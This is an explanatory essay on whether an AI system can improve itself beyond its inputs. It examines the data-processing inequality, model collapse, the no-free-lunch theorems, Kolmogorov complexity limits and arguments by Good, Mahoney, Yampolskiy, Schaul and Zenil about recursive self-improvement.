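# Whether an AI system can improve itself beyond what its inputs contain

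## The argument and its terms

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or its successor, including its ability to make further improvements. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed it since the 1960s. It has become a practical matter in the last few years because AI systems now write much of the code at some of the companies that develop them, and generate part of the data those companies use to train the next model.

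There is a simple objection to the whole idea. An AI system processes what people put into it, and processing something over and over does not make it better than it was. On this view a system that tries to improve itself from its own resources will stall or get worse. Others reply that programs have learned chess and Go by playing against themselves, with no human games to copy, and ended up stronger than any person. Written out as premises, the objection is:

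1. Everything a system produces is a function of what went into it.
2. Processing adds nothing that the input lacked.
3. Output of higher quality than the input would need something that the input lacked.
4. So processing a fixed input again and again cannot raise the quality of what comes out.

The conclusion follows if the words keep the same meaning from line to line. The premise that a program's output depends on its input is close to true by definition. Programs can also draw random numbers, but these alone contain no information about the world. The premise that processing adds nothing has an exact counterpart in information theory, the data-processing inequality, under which processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. The premise about quality has no such theorem to support it. Information is measured in bits, while quality is judged by some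 test or person, so it takes a further argument to get from a limit on information to a limit on quality.

The argument also depends heavily on the word "fixed". *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), a formal treatment of the objection, considers a model that learns from training data it generates itself. It assumes that neither the generating nor the learning uses any signal about the target skill beyond what the model already holds. Under that assumption, the loop produces no new information about the target skill. The result would not apply if the loop included external data or a check against the truth.

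### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

In *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, Pickering (2026) grants that models write code, produce training data and rank outputs for their successors. He calls this assisted optimisation, since people still choose the objectives and validate the data, and gives two reasons to doubt that it could become more than that. The first is that human text is finite and only describes the world, so a model that extracted all the structure in it would still lack direct contact with the causes of what people write about. The second is that models that train on their own output without fresh, grounded data reinforce their own errors. He cites model collapse, the loss of accuracy or variety when successive models learn from the output of earlier ones. The two claims are separate, because a system could stop improving without getting worse, or get worse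 long before it reached any limit set by human text.

*Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning*, an April 2026 article on the technology news site Hackaday, concludes that models need a constant supply of external, human-generated data. It relies on a paper by the computer scientist Hector Zenil, which he and his co-authors have since revised. The current version, *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil and colleagues, 2026), supports a narrower claim. If the only goal in training a successor is to match its predecessor's output, the best possible successor is a copy, so imitation gives no direction for improvement. But the outside data need not remain a constant share of the mix.

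In their calculation, each new model is a weighted average of its predecessor and a fixed body of outside data. The outside data has a weight of one half in the first round, one third in the next, then one quarter, and so on towards zero. After 99 rounds the weight is one hundredth, and the gap between the model and the outside data is one hundredth of its original size and still closing. If the weights shrink faster (a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth), half of the original gap remains permanently, because too little correction accumulates. Even in the favourable case, the model only converges on the outside data, and nothing in this calculation takes it past them. Zenil and colleagues add that the corrective material need not be human text and can instead come from a sensor reading, a failed experiment or a proof checker.

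Schaul (2024), a researcher at Google DeepMind, takes the opposing view in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*. He argues that a system cut off from the outside world can go "vastly beyond" its initial data and knowledge if it meets three conditions. It must get feedback that is informative and stays in line with what its designers want, keep generating sufficiently varied experience, and have enough computing power and memory.

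Schaul's example is a program that reads and writes mathematics. It has a proof checker, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty list of lemmas. The program earns a point for each new verified proof and may add lemmas to the list. Over time it might accumulate enough lemmas to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in number theory that was unsolved when he wrote. Schaul concedes that mathematics is a favourable case, because the checker removes most of the difficulty of getting good feedback. He thought that no training method for language models in 2024 had feedback good enough for a general version of such a system.

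Some intermediate positions concern the pace of self-improvement and don't require a ceiling on it. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* treats data as a constraint that slows progress, with synthetic data (training data that a model produces) working fairly well on tasks where someone can verify the answer. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff, meaning a sudden escalation in ability.

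### Garbage in, garbage out

The popular form of the objection is the saying "garbage in, garbage out". Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) traces it to an Indiana newspaper of 10 November 1957, which reported it as slang among the US Army's computer programmers. (Other accounts credit George Fuechsel, an early programmer at IBM.) William Mellin, one of the Army programmers, explained that "if the problem has been sloppily programmed the answer will be just as incorrect." Programmers used the phrase in debugging, when they checked whether the results met the original requirements. Mellin was warning that the machine would not correct a programmer's mistakes.

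The saying soon took on a broader meaning. Zimmer (2005), in *GIGO (1961)*, quotes Vice-Admiral John Hayward, who told the *Los Angeles Times* in July 1961 that "the system is only as good as the men who operate it". Mellin had said that faults get through, but Hayward made the much bigger claim that there is a limit on how good the result can be. That December a reader, W. E. Patton, complained to the same newspaper that data-processing staff used the word "gigo" to defend themselves, when a properly designed system would include controls on its results.

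A rule about bad input does not cover what decent input can yield. Suppose someone takes 100 readings from a thermometer whose errors are random and typically about one degree. The average will typically be off by about a tenth of a degree, which makes it more accurate than most of the individual readings. It is no better than the 100 readings taken together, because it came from them. So "better than the input" might mean better than a typical item, better than the best item, or better than everything in the input combined, and the objection is strong only against the last of these. Averaging also cannot correct a consistent error. If the thermometer always reads two degrees high, so will the average, and more readings from the same instrument will not reveal the error.

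### Good's intelligence explosion

The objection targets an idea that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965) opens by declaring that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make.

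Good's argument requires a machine that gets better at making improvements. A system that gains five points on a test in every round of training, always by the same method, improves its results but not its method. Good had in mind a system whose gains grow from five points to six, eight and eleven because each version is a better designer than the last. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes a scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy that makes the same distinction. Self-modification changes a system's code without necessarily improving it. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework, with diminishing returns. Strong recursive self-improvement raises the capability to improve. Zhang and colleagues put virtually all current language models in the weak category and find no deployed system that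 has convincingly reached the strong one.

Some writers define the term by who does the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, while people still chose the goals. A case can fit one of the two definitions but not the other. A company whose staff set every research direction could still see each model speed up work on the next, and a fully autonomous system might improve a little and then level off.

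If the objection is sound, an AI system can't make even ordinary gains by reprocessing a fixed input, so it can't produce Good's intelligence explosion that way either. If the objection fails, ordinary gains are possible, but separate evidence is needed to show whether they compound.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers train it in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists data, labour and computing power among the resources these stages use. Developers first collect and clean a very large number of examples from the internet. In pre-training, they adjust the weights to make the model better at predicting the next piece of each text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

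Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. People often label the initial examples. When the examples are the model's own outputs, usually after some selection, the process is called bootstrapping or self-training.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts, each attempt earns a reward, and training makes the rewarded kinds of output more likely. The model doesn't need a correct answer to copy, but someone or something has to decide which attempts deserve the reward. Much of the disagreement about self-improvement is about where that decision comes from.

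### What counts as an input, and what counts as better

Suppose a new taxi driver shuts himself in a room for a month with a street map, the traffic code and a ruler. The map is his data, and the traffic code is his set of rules, which determine which routes are legal. The ruler shows which of two routes is shorter, so it gives him an outside check, meaning a test whose result the learner does not determine. His month of thinking time corresponds to a machine's computation. He cannot drive the streets, time the journeys or find out that a bridge closed this morning, so he has no new measurements.

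At the end of the month he knows no more facts about the city than the map contained. If the council built a street after the map was printed, he does not know about it. But he is more skilled, because he can plan short routes between places he had never thought to connect. He is also faster, answering in seconds instead of minutes. All the routes were on the map from the start, in the sense that the map and the traffic code determine them, but he could not have named them on the first day.

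The objection is right about the driver's facts, but whether it is right about his skill depends on what counts as input. If only the map counts, the input stayed fixed while the driver got better, so the conclusion is false. If his thinking time also counts, the conclusion holds but no longer applies to him, because he added more input every day. The same goes for an AI developer who runs more computation over the same text.

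The driver's skill also has a ceiling, since no route can be shorter than the shortest one. He may start far below it, though, and we have to look to find out how far. He might also work out a better way of studying maps, so that learning the next city takes him two weeks instead of a month. That would improve his ability to improve, and his month with the map would have made it possible.

For AI systems, "better" always means better by some measure. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define self-improvement as a system helping to produce a version of itself or its outputs that some evaluator judges to be better. They rank evaluators from formal proof checkers, the strongest, to a model's evaluation of its own work, the weakest, and observe that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger where the evaluator is stronger.

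### Closed loops

A closed loop is a training process that takes in nothing new after it starts, though its designers may have built in rules, a checker or a simulator. In a self-judged loop, the model supplies the examples and decides which are good. The driver would be in a self-judged loop if he threw away the ruler and kept whichever routes looked right to him.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) gives an example of a loop with an outside check. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, writes short programs in the language Lua and predicts what each will print. Running the program gives the true answer, and the model trains on the cases it got wrong. No human or stronger model supplies the problems or the answers. The model's accuracy on a fresh exam roughly doubled.

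Authors use "closed" in different ways, which accounts for some of their disagreement. Chen and colleagues call a loop closed when no human reviews the changes, even if a proof checker validates every change. For Schaul, a closed system has no inputs or outputs once it is running, but it may contain a proof checker from the start. Zenil and colleagues call a loop closed when the current model generates the examples and its successor trains mainly to match them. By their definition, Schaul's theorem-proving program is open, because the checker can reject a proof regardless of the model's confidence. They say that self-play and formal mathematics are not counterexamples to their position. Zenil and colleagues therefore agree with Schaul that a model can improve using material it generates if something independent of the model decides what counts as success.

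Schaul and Zenil's group still differ in how hopeful they are about broad abilities. A proof checker and the rules of chess can stay the same as the player improves. Judging a scientific theory or a research plan is harder, and a system that improves across many fields may need to improve its standards of judgement too. Schaul proposes many narrow games, each with a reliable score, and a further critic to choose which games are worth playing. He admits that a system that invents its own games would have no well-defined score for inventing them. Zenil and colleagues see the same gap and ask what would then stop the system from mistaking agreement with itself for being right.

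## What information theory says processing cannot add

The mathematical basis for the objection is the data-processing inequality, a theorem about mutual information. Mutual information is the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, explains the idea with a guessing game. A dealer draws a playing card and you guess its suit. The four suits are equally likely, so your uncertainty is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the suit. If the dealer tells you that the card is red, two suits remain and your uncertainty falls to 1 bit, so the colour carries 1 bit of mutual information about the suit. If the dealer instead tells you that the card is a seven, all four suits remain equally likely, so the number carries no information about the suit.

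In symbols, the uncertainty (or entropy) of a quantity X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each value. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after you learn Y. The mutual information is the difference:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Information is never negative, because you can always ignore a fact that doesn't help. It is also always about something in particular. A page of random digits takes many bits to write down, but it contains no information about the card.

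### The theorem and its proof

Suppose a process produces Z from Y and has no other access to X. It may use random numbers, as long as they have nothing to do with X. By the data-processing inequality, Z then carries no more information about X than Y did, or I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Suppose a witness sees the colour of the card and tells you over a bad telephone line, on which you hear the wrong colour one time in ten. X is the suit, Y is the colour the witness saw and Z is the colour you heard. The proof counts the information that Y and Z jointly give about the suit in two ways, once starting with Y and once starting with Z.

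1. Begin with what the witness saw, which is worth 1 bit. What you heard adds nothing to it, because the errors on the line have nothing to do with the suit. The total is 1 bit.
2. Now begin with what you heard. Because of the errors it is worth only about 0.53 bits. Learning what the witness saw then adds the other 0.47, and the total is 1 bit again.
3. An extra fact can't be worth less than nothing. So what you heard can't be worth more than the total, and the total is what the witness saw.

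In symbols, the same steps are I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z), where I(X;Z|Y) is zero and I(X;Y|Z) is at least zero.

Processing doesn't always lose information. As *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) notes, the processed data Z carries as much information about X as the original data Y does when Z keeps everything in Y that bears on X. If you flip a coin 100 times and write down only the number of heads, you lose the order of the flips but no information about whether the coin is biased.

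### Ten thousand flips from a hundred

If a coin lands heads 60 times in 100, the natural estimate of its chance of heads is 0.6. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.049. Roughly speaking, the true chance lies between 0.50 and 0.70.

Suppose a coin lands heads in 60 of 100 flips. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.049 and a 95% range of about 0.50 to 0.70 for its chance of heads. The simplest model of those flips is a program that prints "heads" 60% of the time. If it runs 10,000 times, it will print about 6,000 heads, and applying the same formula to that output gives a standard error of 0.0049 and a range of 0.59 to 0.61. The estimate looks ten times as precise, though nobody has flipped the coin again. If the coin's true chance of heads is 0.52, the first range includes it and the second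 excludes it. The formula correctly measures how precisely the 10,000 outputs determine the program's chance of heads, but those outputs depend on the coin only through the original 100 flips, so they add no information about it.

Statisticians can correct for this by multiplying the apparent standard error by √(1 + m/n), where m is the number of synthetic items and n the number of real ones. *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal* (Decruyenaere et al., 2023) derives this correction for a single synthetic dataset, following earlier work by Raab and others. For the coin, the corrected standard error is 0.0049 × √101, or 0.0492. This is slightly worse than the 0.0490 from the real flips alone, because the program's own randomness adds noise. Generating more flips reduces that noise, but the error never drops below 0.0490.

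In simulations with artificial patient records, Decruyenaere and colleagues found that analysts who treat synthetic data as real would report nonexistent effects unacceptably often. A correction for this problem was not enough when neural networks generated the records, because it assumes that errors shrink at the usual rate as the real sample grows. With neural networks, they shrink more slowly.

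When a language model simulates survey respondents, generating more answers reduces only the noise in the simulation and does not narrow any gap between the model and real people, according to *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025). The gap was much larger for answers to middle-school mathematics questions than for social opinions.

Unlike the coin program, simulated respondents can add information about the public that a small sample lacks, because the language model producing their answers has learned from a great deal of text besides the survey. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) tests how much this helps by drawing small samples from the responses of 96,200 people, adding as many as 200 simulated answers per question, and checking whether the resulting ranges still include the true average as often as they should.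 Any gain comes from the model's training text, which is another input.

### The theorem applied to self-training

In an appendix to *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang and colleagues apply the inequality to a model that trains on its own output. X is the target capability, meaning the skill that the model should acquire. Pₜ stands for the model's weights in round t. The model generates training data Qₜ from those weights, and training then combines Pₜ and Qₜ to produce the next weights, Pₜ₊₁. This gives a chain:

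X → Pₜ → (Pₜ, Qₜ) → Pₜ₊₁

The chain holds if, as already assumed, the loop gets no signal about X from outside Pₜ, and if the random numbers it uses are independent of X. Pₜ and the data Qₜ together then contain no more information about X than Pₜ alone. The new weights come from that pair, so I(Pₜ₊₁;X) ≤ I(Pₜ;X). The same argument applies in every round, so the hundredth model has no more information about X than the first. Wang and colleagues call this Generative Containment, and it holds for any method of generating and training that meets both conditions.

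In the coin example, X is the true chance of heads and P₀ is the program's setting of 0.6. If the 10,000 generated flips happen to include 5,950 heads, the next program's setting is 0.595. That change came from the random number generator, so it provides no information about the coin.

An outside check breaks the assumption that Pₜ is the only source of information about X. Suppose that before each round of training, someone who knows the coin tells the system whether its current setting is too high or too low. The next setting then depends on the coin through that answer as well as through the old setting. The new weights can now contain information about X that the old weights lack, so the term that was zero in the proof no longer has to be. Each yes-or-no verdict supplies at most 1 bit, so 1,000 verdicts supply at most 1,000 bits. The system can gain this information even if it generated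 every example it trains on.

The theorem is sound, but it is less clear what it means to treat a capability as X. The coin's bias is an unknown fact about the world, whereas the answer to every sum follows from the rules of arithmetic. Shannon's measure of uncertainty does not include how long a calculation takes, so the uncertainty about a sum is zero for anyone who knows the rules. A limit on gaining information therefore does not limit skills of this kind.

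### From no new information to no better performance

The objection also assumes that a system with no new information about the world cannot perform better. This is true for some tasks. If someone in another room flips a fair coin and hides the result, no amount of computation will let you guess it correctly more than half the time on average. Computation also cannot reveal the new street missing from the taxi driver's map, or the outcome of an experiment that nobody has run and that existing evidence does not settle. In each case, several answers fit all the information you have, and you need a new observation to tell which is right.

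Even for unknown facts, the limit applies to an ideal reasoner who has already extracted everything from the evidence. A badly trained model that saw 60 heads in 100 flips and put the chance of heads at 0.9 could improve a great deal by going over the same flips again, but only up to the best estimate the flips support.

For other tasks the input settles the answer, and the step fails. The number 8,051 has exactly two prime factors, 83 and 97. They were fixed as soon as someone wrote the number down, so in Shannon's sense a person who works them out has learned nothing. But that person can now answer a question that they couldn't answer before. (Accessible information is the name for the part of an input that a procedure with limited computation can extract, and it can grow while mutual information stays the same.)

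A model can also turn information it already has into better answers. Suppose it solves a problem in four attempts out of ten, and no single wrong answer turns up more than one time in ten. After 100 attempts, the most common answer will almost certainly be the right one. Training the model to give that answer straight away could raise its accuracy on the problem from 40% to nearly 100%. Sampling from the old model was already enough to identify the right answer, so the new weights contain no more information about it. If the model's most common answer is wrong, the same procedure will train it to repeat the mistake. Wang and colleagues report that a loop grading answers by majority vote raised a small model's average on seven mathematics tests from 42.6% to 48.9%.

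Mutual information assumes a reader who knows all the relevant probabilities, and *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proves that the data processing inequality can fail for a reader who doesn't. In its counterexample, roughly, the number of customers in a shop varies from day to day around an average, and the more a day's count exceeds the average, the likelier the owner is to go home happy. If you know that 40 people came today but don't know the average, you can't say much about the owner's mood. If someone subtracts the average and tells you "plus six", you can predict the mood better, although subtraction is only processing. This is weaker support for self-improvement than it seems, because whoever did the subtraction knew the average, so the processing brought in a fact from outside.

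In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil and colleagues accept the data processing inequality but doubt that it settles much. A theorem prover and a program that only fits curves face the same limit if they start from the same evidence, so you can't predict from the limit which of them will find more.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

The no-free-lunch theorems state that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. If real problems were drawn evenly from all possible ones, no system could become a better learner in general, and recursive self-improvement would be impossible.

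A small case shows why the theorems are true. Six lamps are in a row. You can see that the first five are on, off, on, off, on, and you have to guess the sixth. Only two patterns match what you can see, one ending in off and one in on. If every pattern is equally likely, guessing "off" because the lamps alternate is right half the time, and so is guessing "on". *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) states the general result that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all two-way classification problems.

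David Wolpert, who proved the first of these theorems in the 1990s, illustrates them with cross-validation, a common way to choose between methods. Researchers hold back part of their data, test each method on that part and keep the best. Averaged over all possible problems, a researcher who keeps the worst method does equally well. But Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, rejects the conclusion that all methods are equally good in practice. He uses the uniform average as a mathematical tool and does not claim that the problems people face are spread evenly over all conceivable ones. How well an algorithm performs depends on how closely it matches the problems it is used on.

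The even spread is a very strange assumption. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* describes how, for a finite set of equally likely search problems, the result holds exactly when shuffling the values in any problem gives another problem in the set. For the theorem to apply to the search for mountain tops, a relief map cut into small squares and reassembled at random would have to be as likely as the real one. On real maps, high ground is usually next to other high ground, so walking uphill is a good way to find a summit.

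Goldblum and colleagues make the same point using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Among all sequences of a given length, at most one in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the sequence. So an average over all problems is almost entirely an average over patternless ones, where there is nothing to learn. Real datasets, however, compress well. The group also showed that networks designed for images could learn from tables of airline delays and advertising clicks, which suggests quite different kinds of data share some structure.

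Wolpert would caution that a preference for simple explanations is itself an assumption about the world, and a learner that relies on it has no guarantee in advance that it will help. The evidence that it does is empirical. He also notes that the theorems have exceptions. In some forms of self-play, where players cooperate to train a champion that then faces opponents, certain algorithms do better than others even when averaged over all problems.

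### "Conservation of information"

*Model Collapse without Human Intelligence*, a blog post from August 2026, goes well beyond these theorems. It invokes a "principle of conservation of information", under which "specified or functional information" stays the same or declines unless a conscious intelligence sustains it. The post concludes that no number of training rounds can take an AI system beyond what people put into it unless a conscious agent steps in.

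The idea of conservation of information comes from William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher. In Evolution News & Views' *Conservation of Information Made Simple*, he describes it as mainly his own work with Robert Marks, developed within the intelligent design movement, which holds that life shows signs of a designer. His central argument is about searches, such as looking for treasure buried under one of a million plots on an island. Digging at random succeeds one time in a million. A good map might raise the chance to one in ten, but the searcher would have to find the map first, and Dembski's bound puts the chance of that at no more than one in 100,000. Finding the map and then digging is therefore no more likely to succeed than digging at random. In *The Conservation of Information*, he concludes that information can originate only from a prior information source.

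The arithmetic is right for someone who picks a map blindly from all possible maps, because most of those maps are wrong and on average they don't help. This result is close to the no-free-lunch theorems and has the same weakness when applied to a world with structure. A hunter with a metal detector is not choosing blindly. The detector is a source of information about the treasure, as Dembski's conclusion requires, but it is not conscious, and the calculation doesn't require the source to be. The blog post itself says at one point that knowledge may come from "other external sources".

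*Icons of ID* (2004), an article on the evolution blog The Panda's Thumb, quotes Wolpert's judgement that Dembski's use of the no-free-lunch theorems was "fatally informal and imprecise". In *Biocomplexity article by William Dembski scores 2*, a contributor to the Peaceful Science forum disputes Dembski's more recent claim that an evolutionary program can output only what its programmers put in. The contributor cites a genetic algorithm, a program that varies candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. A sceptic insisted that the algorithm was only repeating what its programmer had given it, but the sceptic could not find the solution that the algorithm found.

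The blog post also argues that proof checkers and similar tools inherit their intelligence from the people who wrote them. People did write the rules, and those rules are an input. But a proof checker contains a test for whether a proof is correct, not the proofs themselves, which a person or program still has to find.

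## Whether a program can write a better program

The data-processing inequality limits how much one uncertain quantity can reveal about another on average. A similar limit applies to single programs. No program can print another program that is much more complex than itself, in a technical sense of "complex". Sceptics of recursive self-improvement have relied on this limit since at least 2008. If better programs had to be more complex, it would come close to ruling out a program that writes a better one.

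### Kolmogorov complexity

The technical sense is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of an object's shortest program. In symbols, as Zenil and colleagues define it, with U for the machine that runs the programs and |p| for the length of program p in bits:

K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}

A string of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 has a very low complexity, because "print 01 half a million times" produces all of it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that produces it is much shorter than one that quotes it in full. Switching to another programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. No program can calculate the complexity of every object, but anyone can establish an upper bound by giving a program that produces the object, and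 the limit on self-improvement requires only an upper bound.

Suppose program p prints program q. Take the shortest description of p and add a fixed instruction: "build this program, run it, and print what it prints". The combination is itself a program that prints q, so the shortest program for q can't be longer than that:

K(q) ≤ K(p) + c

Here c is the length of the added instruction, which is the same for every p. If p also reads an input, the input's complexity is added to the right-hand side.

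The limit on how complex a program's output can be includes an added constant, which people often leave out. *Is there a model for RSI?* (Mahoney 2008), a post to the SL4 mailing list, lists among the arguments against recursive self-improvement (RSI) that a machine "cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity". A reply under the same title (McCabe 2008) quotes a counterexample from another member, Peter de Blanc. A machine prints a copy of itself with the model number raised by one, and each copy does the same. This produces infinitely many descendants, all different. Only finitely many machines can be no more complex than the first, so some descendant must be more complex than it. The parent of the earliest such descendant printed a machine more complex than itself.

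McCabe granted that this was correct but thought it beside the point. It is beside the point if the aim is to build something clever, because a higher model number doesn't make a better machine. But it leaves a gap in the argument, since if each generation can add up to c bits, a thousand generations might add a thousand times c.

### Mahoney's model

Mahoney had asked the list for a model in which agents improve themselves without an external test, and in September 2008 he filled that gap by posting a draft of his own. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) summarises it.

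In this model, a goal is a rule that gives every number a score. A program gets a time limit t and outputs a number, or 0 if it has not finished by then. It has the goal if extra time never lowers its score and can always raise it further. One program improves on another if both have the same goal and, roughly, the first scores higher in the same time. When a program receives the special input −1, it prints the text of its successor. A program is recursively self-improving if it starts an endless line of successors, each of which improves on the one before it.

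The bound follows from asking what it takes to describe the nth program in the line. You need the text of the first program, the number n, and a fixed instruction to feed in −1 and move to the successor until you reach number n. Together these determine the nth program completely. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n digits, so:

K(Pₙ) ≤ K(P₁) + log₂ n + a small remainder

The remainder covers the instruction and a few bits to mark where the number ends. A million generations therefore add about 20 bits, and a billion add about 30. Yampolskiy infers that self-improving software could gain very little knowledge in practice.

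Scores can grow without limit even when complexity is tightly limited. Suppose a program's score is the number it outputs, and program i outputs its time limit multiplied by i. With a limit of a million steps, the first program outputs a million, the second outputs two million, and the millionth outputs a trillion. Every program scores higher than its parent, so the sequence meets Mahoney's definition. The text of the millionth program differs from that of the first only in containing the number 1,000,000 instead of 1, which accounts for the 20 bits.

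Multiplying by a larger number would not normally be called intelligence, and Mahoney had described the program he wrote to accompany his draft as "rather trivial". Two days after posting it, he conceded a larger problem in a message quoted in *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008). Under his definitions, a program that rewrites itself was no different from an ordinary program with a goal. He wanted to capture improvement that uses no information beyond what was available at the start. He would have counted books on how to write books and the computer-aided design of faster computers. He excluded human education and evolution because the goal of the teacher, or of selection, differs from the learner's.

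### Yampolskiy's arguments

Yampolskiy also offers a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program R₁ can't solve some problem, but it modifies its own code and the modified program can. R₁ made the modification, so the modification was part of a way for R₁ to solve the problem. R₁ could therefore solve it all along, which contradicts the assumption. Mahoney's 2008 list includes the same idea, that an agent that could reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent "would already be that smart".

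The problem is that "can't" could mean "can't within some amount of time" or "can't ever". Suppose R₁ multiplies by repeated addition. To multiply two numbers close to a trillion, it needs nearly a trillion additions, which take more than eleven days at a million additions a second, so it can't give the answer within a day. Now suppose it spends an hour testing rewrites of its own code on small multiplications, where it can check the results by adding, and finds long multiplication. The new version needs only 144 single-digit products and finishes almost instantly. There is no contradiction, because R₁ could meet the one-day deadline only by first becoming its successor.

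The proof is valid if "can't" means "can't ever, given unlimited time and memory". On that reading, it covers only problems that R₁ would never solve, however long it ran, and a program can become far more useful without solving any of those. At the start of the same paper, Yampolskiy counts solving the same problems faster as a form of improvement. His example is a program that speeds up other programs and is applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the next 3%, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain. The proof by contradiction implies neither the early gains nor the eventual limit.

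Yampolskiy's "Munchausen obstacle" is named after Baron Munchausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. A system complex enough to improve itself may be too complex to understand itself. Yampolskiy gives the example of a squirrel, which doesn't have the mental capacity to understand how a squirrel's brain works. A cleverer system would have more capacity but also more to understand, so it might stop understanding itself as it improved. He adds that a system that modelled itself completely would need all its memory for the model. Any extra memory would become part of the system, so the model would have to include that too, and so on without end.

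The regress about memory has a known solution. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could build a copy of itself, which raises the same puzzle because a blueprint of the whole machine would seem to need a blueprint of the blueprint. In his design, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the machine has a builder, a copier, a controller that runs the two, and a tape that describes all three but not itself. The copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it. The builder then follows the duplicate as instructions, and the controller attaches the remaining copy to the new machine. The same description is both copied as text and followed as instructions, so no infinite series of descriptions is needed.

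Kleene's recursion theorem, a result in the theory of computation, extends this from copying to self-examination. As Zhang and colleagues explain, it guarantees that some program can obtain its own complete code and simulate it for a set number of steps. The simulation runs no faster than the program itself, so the program can't foresee everything it will do, but it doesn't need to in order to test a new multiplication routine. They note that the theorem doesn't show that any current language model works this way. They conjecture that this kind of self-examination marks a threshold below which self-improvement degenerates.

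No theorem settles whether a system can be too complicated to understand itself. Mahoney thought people probably weren't, because he estimated that the genetic instructions for a brain take about 10 million bits, while a brain can learn about a billion bits of knowledge. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that programmers have access to their own DNA and still don't understand how it gives rise to their intelligence. The answer depends on the particular system and how well it divides into parts. For example, a program would not need to understand the rest of its code to discover long multiplication.

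The comparison with perpetual motion is weaker. Yampolskiy suggests treating intelligence as a resource, like time or memory, so that a system could not make extra intelligence from nothing, just as a machine cannot make extra energy. Physicists have strong evidence that energy is conserved. The closest counterpart to energy here is Kolmogorov complexity, which a closed system can increase only very slowly. The comparison works only if intelligence and complexity go together, and it gives no reason to think they do. A computer also draws electricity for as long as it runs, whereas a perpetual motion machine would have to run without any outside energy.

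### Recognising a better successor

Even if a program can write a better one, it may not be able to tell that the new one is better. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given behaviour, such as answering a certain question correctly. Yampolskiy notes that the theorem applies to arbitrarily chosen programs, and that someone who designs a program for a purpose may avoid the problem. Comparing versions is also difficult because one may be better at chess and another at poker.

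In another post in June 2008, Mahoney described a partial exception to his own claim that an agent able to test a smarter one would already be that smart. Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. A parent program that can't find the two prime factors of an enormous number can still multiply the factors its offspring proposes to see whether they are right. Two versions of a program can also play chess against each other to determine which is better.

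He was not satisfied with this. Once a program plays chess perfectly, it cannot improve at chess any further. Factoring larger and larger numbers would provide endless harder tests, but nobody had proved that factoring is hard, and he thought that choosing hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them. He also worried that randomly modified copies would be worse than their parents on average, and that such tests would be too crude to pick out the few that were better. These are serious practical doubts about how well the tests work, but the limit on complexity has no bearing on them.

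### Troynikov's argument

Anton Troynikov, who posts on Twitter as @atroyn, tied complexity directly to intelligence. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, quotes most of his argument:

1. Intelligence is the ability to make correct predictions about the world from the available information.
2. Every program that makes predictions has a Kolmogorov complexity.
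3. A more intelligent program captures more of the world's complexity, so it must be more complex than a less intelligent one.
4. Recursive self-improvement needs a program that can write a more intelligent, and therefore more complex, successor.
5. No program can do that.

The LessWrong author accepts the last step, at least for a program that writes its successor before observing the world, but rejects the third. An ideal reasoner needs only a starting set of probabilities and a rule for updating them, which a fairly short program can provide. Specifying a poor reasoner takes extra information about which mistakes it makes in which cases, so a poor reasoner can be far more complex than a good one.

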